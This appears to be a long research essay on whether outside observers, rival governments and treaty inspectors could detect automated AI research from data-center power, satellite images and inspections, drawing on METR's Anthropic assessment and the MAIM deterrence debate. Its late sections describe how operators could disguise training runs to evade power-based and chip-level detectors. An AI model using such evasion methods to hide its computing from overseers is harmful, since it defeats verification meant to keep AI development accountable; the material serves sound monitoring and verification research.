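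OpenAI's total spending provides a check on the price and power assumptions. According to Epoch AI, the company had about 0.6 GW of computing at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, an average of roughly 1.25 GW. It has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion, or about $36,500 per megawatt per day. At this rate, $1.2 million a day would pay for 33 MW of capacity, or about 26 MW of load, which is close to the first estimate.

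The biggest problem is that the median doesn't reflect how much the heaviest users consume. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over 11 times the median. If use follows a log-normal distribution, a common model for quantities with a few very high values, the average is about 6.3 times the median. Applying that ratio to November's figure raises the estimate for 1,000 researchers from 29 MW to about 180 MW. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers had daily bills of up to $23,000.

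A reasonable estimate for 1,000 researchers is therefore 30 to 180 MW, or about 2 to 10 percent of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet has probably grown a good deal since then, so the share is likely lower now. At the site in the worked example, 20 percent of the chips draw 160 MW when busy, which is enough for all of these agents except at the top of the range, where they would need slightly more.

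The agents also did a lot of work for that amount of power. In mid-August, when median use was a quarter of November's, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per day, or roughly one agent running all day and night for each person.

By the same conversion, the median figure implies that power for 1,000 researchers' agents grew from about 7 MW in August to 29 MW in November. Outside observers could not pick out a 22 MW increase spread over the many sites OpenAI rents.

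These numbers cover the agents' own inference, such as writing code and reading results. The experiments the agents start use much more power. If about half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW went to R&D, R&D had roughly 950 MW at the end of 2025. If final training runs took about 10 percent of that, as Epoch AI estimated for 2024, about 850 MW would have been left for agents, experiments and other research.

There is no public figure for how much of that computing AI agents control. An experiment draws the same power whether a person or an agent starts it, so a company could hand over most of its research to agents without moving any chips from serving. Only the agents' own inference would add to the load.

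### If experiments need more chips

The best argument that outsiders would notice a research loop is that the loop would need more computing power than the company has. AI agents can propose thousands of experiments, but each one has to run on chips. If progress depends on experiments, the company would soon have to build or rent more capacity.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a simple model where research labour L and research computing C matter equally, progress is:

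progress = [(C^ρ + L^ρ) ÷ 2]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, each input limits what the other can achieve. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of computing. Suppose a company starts with C and L both equal to 1, and AI agents then increase its research labour a hundredfold.

| Situation | Progress if σ = 0.5 | Progress if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times the labour, same chips | 1.98 | 30 |
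| 100 times the labour, twice the chips | 3.92 | 33 |

When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour would less than double the pace of progress without more chips. Doubling the chips would then nearly double it again, so the company has a strong reason to get more. When σ is 2, the agents speed up progress thirtyfold on the existing chips, and doubling the chips would add only about 8 percent.

Whitfill and Wu's results fall on either side of this line, depending on how large useful experiments must be, and Chan and colleagues favour the result below 1. OpenAI supports part of the case for a bottleneck, describing compute as a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The company's spending is also consistent with a bottleneck. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch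 also thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final training run used less.

Those who doubt the computing bottleneck argue that better researchers need less computing power per discovery. They can test an idea on a small model, stop a failing run early and catch bugs before they waste a week of chip time. More efficient training methods also let the same chips run more experiments. In this view, AI agents could keep finding improvements on a fixed stock of hardware for a long time.

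The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a new high in August 2026. Agents may have helped researchers get more from their chips, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, which could explain some of the increase.

If small experiments are enough, the company can stay within its existing sites, and its power draw changes by the few megawatts in the worked example. If experiments are the bottleneck, a company with no new hardware would first try to use every chip it has. Its sites would then draw more power at night, which an hourly meter could show.

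The company would next move chips from serving customers to research. Suppose the computing power its experiments needed grew fourfold a year, as fast as OpenAI's total computing power grew in both 2024 and 2025. Doubling its research chips would meet that need for only six months, and adding half as many again would meet it for about three and a half months. More efficient software could extend these periods, but a loop that needed ever larger experiments would quickly exhaust the company's own hardware.

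Renting chips could delay construction further. The leading AI developers probably use only a minority of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI, so they could rent many more chips in existing buildings. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Satellite images would not show a change of tenant, and power draw might stay the same if the previous tenant had kept the chips busy.

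If the company did build, outsiders would see the site long before it opened. Gigawatt-scale data centers can take two years or less to build, and cleared land is visible early in that period. Outsiders would have more difficulty telling what the site was for. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while serving around a billion users, so another new site could be for research, customers or both.

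A lack of construction is more informative, but only if experiments are the bottleneck. An observer who was confident of that, and who could rule out large new leases, could conclude that a company with no new buildings was limited to a brief acceleration. If small experiments are enough, a lack of construction would not be evidence against a speedup in research.

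## The faster progress of 2025 and 2026 as a test of the outside signals

An outside evaluator found that Anthropic's AI research sped up considerably after October 2025, probably in large part because of help from AI. Outsiders learned about the speed-up mainly from model scores, company disclosures and evaluators working inside Anthropic, and hardly at all from its data centers.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

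METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR explains that its staff also saw scores for unreleased models, separate compute figures for different kinds of training, and forecasts for a future model. None of this information would be visible from outside a data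 center.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 2 between the later and earlier rates would mean that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

| Estimate | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|
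| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 |
| Estimate that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

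METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so the research loop was not fully automated.

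Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities work and safety work before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

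1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

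The public and private accounts had differed before. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

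Power measurements could not have shown whether the factor was 1.8 or 2.1. They could not have confirmed the November statement either, because it was based partly on models that Anthropic had not yet finished.

### Anthropic's data centers over the same months

The most prominent site that Anthropic uses is Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana. In a version of its database that covers 96 sites, Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, which made it the largest site by power but the third largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI's later figure for Colossus 2 is higher.

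A single capacity figure cannot show whether New Carlisle grew faster after October 2025. An observer would need estimates for several dates, both for New Carlisle and for every other site where Anthropic rents chips, including SpaceX's. Anthropic's share of a rented site can also grow while the site stays the same size.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus 1 launched, or grown about 3.3 times a year. The same rate fits the months before and after October 2025, so the trend shows no sign that research at Anthropic sped up. But it is weak evidence about Anthropic's own hardware, because the record belongs to whichever company has the largest site at the time.

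Trackers could probably have noticed a large change in how fast the hardware itself was growing. Suppose Anthropic's total capacity had been doubling every seven months and then began to double every three and a half months. After about three and a half months, it would have been 1.4 times as large as the old trend predicted, which is about the typical error in Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. After seven months, it would have been twice as large as predicted. But this assumes that the trackers knew which chips Anthropic was using.

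### Less training compute than outsiders thought

Even a perfect record of Anthropic's hardware could have misled observers about its models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

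Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on social media and added that many of the models used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The figure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN's post that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26.

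A run of 10^26 operations is small for a site like New Carlisle. At the peak 8-bit speed used to define H100-equivalents, the site could do about 1.6 × 10^21 operations a second. If a training run achieved 30 percent of that speed, the time needed would be:

10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 1.6 × 10^21) ≈ 206,000 seconds, or about 2.4 days

Spread over 90 days, the same run would need less than 3 percent of the site's chips, or about 27 MW of its IT power. An outsider who assumed that the whole site had spent those 90 days training one model would estimate about 3.8 × 10^27 operations, nearly 40 times too many.

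The size of a data center therefore gives only an upper limit on the compute behind a model, and sometimes a very loose one. It also says nothing about how much the developer got from each operation. Cotra describes a model's capabilities in terms of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The multiplier measures how much algorithms have improved. If it doubles, the same training compute produces a model as capable as one that would previously have needed twice as much. Satellite images can help bound estimates of training compute but cannot reveal the multiplier.

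Anthropic's newly published data on pretraining loss offer better evidence about the result. Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text before reinforcement learning. Lower loss is better, and it falls when a developer uses more compute or better algorithms. Kaplan's charts go back to the first Claude model in 2023 and include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders could not have obtained these results from photographs of New Carlisle.

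### Why this was not a speed-up on fixed hardware

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could still have been adding chips. R&D compute also covers experiments, and Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, judging by its IPO filing and Epoch AI's estimate for 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this growth should get much of the credit. Tadepalli uses a simple model of software progress:

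software progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes each researcher K times as productive, the company has K times as many ideas to test, so it has a reason to expand its R&D compute by the same factor. If it does, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by labour's 55 percent gives AI a direct share of about 44 percent.

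In the same model, any estimate of AI's contribution depends strongly on how much R&D compute grew. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast with unchanged R&D compute, AI would have to make research labour about 5.3 times as productive. If R&D compute grew in proportion, AI would only have to make research labour 2.5 times as productive.

Cotra's higher estimate assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute, so they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. They would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 and assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which means squaring that range to get a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour. Cotra then raises the estimate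 to around 10 because new improvements become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

Tadepalli's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI alone caused 80 percent of the speed-up, but it does not show that 44 percent is right. Extra chips are expensive, and taking them from customers reduces revenue, so Anthropic may not have expanded its R&D compute in full proportion. Its R&D compute was also already growing before October 2025, so it would help explain an acceleration only if it began growing faster. METR saw evidence that Tadepalli did not, but much of it is redacted.

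Labour and hardware grew together at Anthropic, so its experience cannot show what a software-only speed-up would look like. Anthropic is also only one company, and it rents computing at sites that other companies own. But its experience does show that research can accelerate without a matching change in the growth of training compute, the input that outsiders have most often tried to estimate from hardware.

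### Which evidence revealed the change

Public benchmarks showed an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. In April 2026, it found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anyone could test those models, so outsiders could see the change without access to the companies.

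The later speed-up at Anthropic was harder to see in public scores. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump with the Mythos model and otherwise unchanged progress. The internal models' scores do not fit that explanation, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher who studies AI progress, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

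Anthropic's statements gave earlier clues. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with it.

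Revenue was a more ambiguous signal. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

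METR's assessment appeared about a year after the faster period began, and it depended on Anthropic's permission. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers regularly report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first and third measurements would address who is doing the research and how many of the chips it uses, neither of which can be determined from a data center's size and power draw.

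## What rival governments and treaty inspectors could see

Governments have tools that Epoch AI and METR lack. They can use military satellites, recruit spies, order domestic utilities to hand over meter readings, and negotiate treaties that let inspectors into data centers. Satellites help them find a data center and estimate its size, but learning what its chips are computing usually takes a spy, an informant or the owner's consent.

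### Finding a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit for reliable satellite detection on the heat a data center must shed. A site of that size holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The smaller the site, the more its cooling equipment looks like an ordinary building's.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
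| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract an analyst's attention.

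The direct evidence for the limit is thin, coming from a test of an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier detected every data center above 10 MW but missed the four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Chip sales provide only a loose upper limit. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which could fill one of the world's largest data centers.

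Even a site at the 10 MW limit could do a lot of computing. At 30 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^18 operations a second. In two days they would exceed the 10^24 operations that one proposed treaty would allow for a training run. In about six months they would reach 10^26, more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. By the earlier estimate of 25 H100s per researcher, they could instead run the agents of 400 typical OpenAI researchers, but not the experiments those agents start.

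The detection limit depends on power, so more computing could escape notice as chips improve. With the chips Epoch AI expects in the fifth building at Omaha, 10 MW of IT power would support about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

Other ways of finding sites need more access than satellites do. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a government can close its airspace to them. Utility records can reveal a large, steady load, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have such loads too, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the records. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because chips training a model exchange data over the site's internal network. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors could detect even an underground site, but only if someone already suspects the location and can place them nearby.

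None of this would be necessary for a research loop at a site like New Carlisle, whose location and approximate size are already public. A rival would only need to know what the chips there were doing.

### Deterrence without a clear view

Some proposals for international security depend on that knowledge. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that countries will watch each other's AI projects and sabotage any that threaten to give one country overwhelming power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

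The argument is that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might quickly develop weapons that no rival could resist. Rivals could not trust promises of peaceful use, so they would have reason to disrupt the project early, with cyberattacks, covert sabotage or, as a last resort, missiles. A government that expected such attacks would be less likely to seek sole control and more willing to negotiate.

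Hendrycks most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out the complete AI research loop without human help. He expects it would take months and be "discernible" to rivals.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals can observe and disrupt such projects because leading AI developers need data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and because most of these companies have lax security. Satellites could therefore locate these data centers, but rivals would need spies to establish that a recursion was under way.

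Critics doubt that rivals would see enough to judge AI progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable measures of it, because new algorithms or model designs can matter as much. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 took much less infrastructure to develop than comparable US models, and it surprised senior US officials.

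Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and not respond. Moving existing chips into a research loop would make the second mistake more likely, because there would be no stockpile to notice.

In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis makes a more basic objection. Deterrence needs a red line that the other side can monitor, but AI takes over research gradually, and a model that is good at ordinary programming is probably useful for AI research too. A country could therefore approach full automation in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

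Abecassis also finds the plan circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But a country that threatens to attack when a rival crosses a red line needs some way to know when that happens, and the inspections were supposed to provide it. He suggests drawing the line earlier, at chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

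The comparison with nuclear weapons has the same weakness. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country can see incoming missiles in time to react, but might not see an AI project at all. Even if the project were public, the country might misjudge what the AI could do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

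These replies are persuasive about vague red lines but less so about detection. Extra months help only if a rival is watching something that changes during those months. If a research loop ran on existing chips, a satellite image taken in its sixth month could look the same as one taken in its first. METR needed interviews and internal data to measure the speed-up at Anthropic.

A well-placed spy might have obtained the same data, so the case for deterrence depends heavily on AI companies remaining easy to spy on. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM accepts that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter expects this to become a problem eventually, but not while security is terrible and there are few leading data centers.

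In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney concludes that policymakers who favour MAIM might choose not to give AI companies the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could keep watching them. He expects that China would probably notice a US intelligence explosion that took months or years, but might miss one that began with a large algorithmic breakthrough. He estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays US AI development by at least six months. That estimate also depends on whether China would attack and whether the United States would back down.

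### What inspectors could check

A treaty could replace some of this guesswork with inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check whether a country is following agreed rules on large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared work is what the country says it is, that it accounts for all the computing at known sites, and that there are no hidden sites.

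| Layer | What it could show about the workload | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A protected record of what each chip ran | Countries may not trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs separate, trusted computers to check the declared work |
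| Whistleblower programmes | What the work is for, if someone who knows comes forward | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | What the work is for, if their answers reveal it | Staff may lie without the interviewer noticing |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything, including plans and internal messages | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

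Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a less robust supplement to these layers.

Chip records would be the most direct evidence of what a site had been running, followed by network taps. Power meters would have a narrower use. The owner would declare the work a site had done, and inspectors would repeat samples of it on a small cluster that both sides had secured. If the results matched, the inspectors would add up the computing needed for all the declared work and compare it with the total estimated from the meter readings. Any excess in the metered total could be undeclared computing. The A100 tests by Kimpson and colleagues showed that this comparison can have a large margin of error.

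Even a complete record of the models, data and code might not show whether a company was running a research loop. For example, a treaty might allow a company to sell coding agents to customers but limit their use in AI research. The company's own researchers could use the same agents on the same chips. Inspectors would need to know who sent each prompt or what the resulting code was for to tell the two uses apart. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that writing technical rules that achieve a policy's purpose is a separate and difficult problem.

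Staff could explain that purpose in interviews or through whistleblower programmes, which need relatively little preparation. But these may become less useful as automation advances, because a company whose agents do most of the research may need fewer people who know about it. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could probably get around the chip records, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress on these tools.

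Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and six included satellites. If inspectors could not verify what some chips were doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the owner switch those chips off and let inspectors check that they stayed off. Power meters are much better suited to checking that chips are off than to verifying what they are doing. Even idle chips draw some power, so a meter could easily distinguish a running hall from one that was completely off.

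### False alarms and deliberate hiding

Inspectors who relied on power readings would also need to know how often those readings were misleading. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study had measured the false-alarm rate of detecting training from power use. He considered such a measurement necessary before regulators could base decisions on the method. He also warned that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations or financial modelling.

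Researchers have since begun to fill this gap. Kimpson and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate for the site-level detector they published in October, though only in simulations. They also simulated eight ways an operator might try to hide a large training run. Only one evaded the detector, and it required the operator to vary the work in each iteration by an extreme amount.

In its strongest form, this trick hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale tests, the trick also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent, so a run that normally took 100 days would take about 190 to 370 on the same chips.

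These results answer only part of Ansari's criticism, because the false-alarm rate at a real site would depend on what other work with a similar rhythm was running there. A company whose research consisted of agents and small experiments would not need to disguise its activity.

Operators can sometimes disguise work from sensors on individual chips too. Kimpson and colleagues report that the accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. Gargiulo and Kulp's data include 680 recordings of deliberately disguised work, and their current probe resisted many but not all of the disguises.

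### What better satellites and utility access would add

A government with its own satellites could photograph a site every few days, so it would notice new buildings sooner than public trackers do. Sharp thermal images would show which halls were running. Sharper images would improve capacity estimates less, because much of the error comes from spare cooling equipment and guesses about chip type.

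Utility data would help more with existing sites, because it could show when a company put idle chips to work or started a large training run. But even the best meter might not show that a company had switched busy chips from serving customers to running its own agents. A foreign government would also find these records hard to get without the utility's cooperation, unless it stole them.

A government can ask AI companies in its own country for the missing information. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report what share of research contributions comes from AI systems, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how much a lack of computing power limits their research. A rival government would see those reports only if the company or its government shared them, or if its own spies obtained them.
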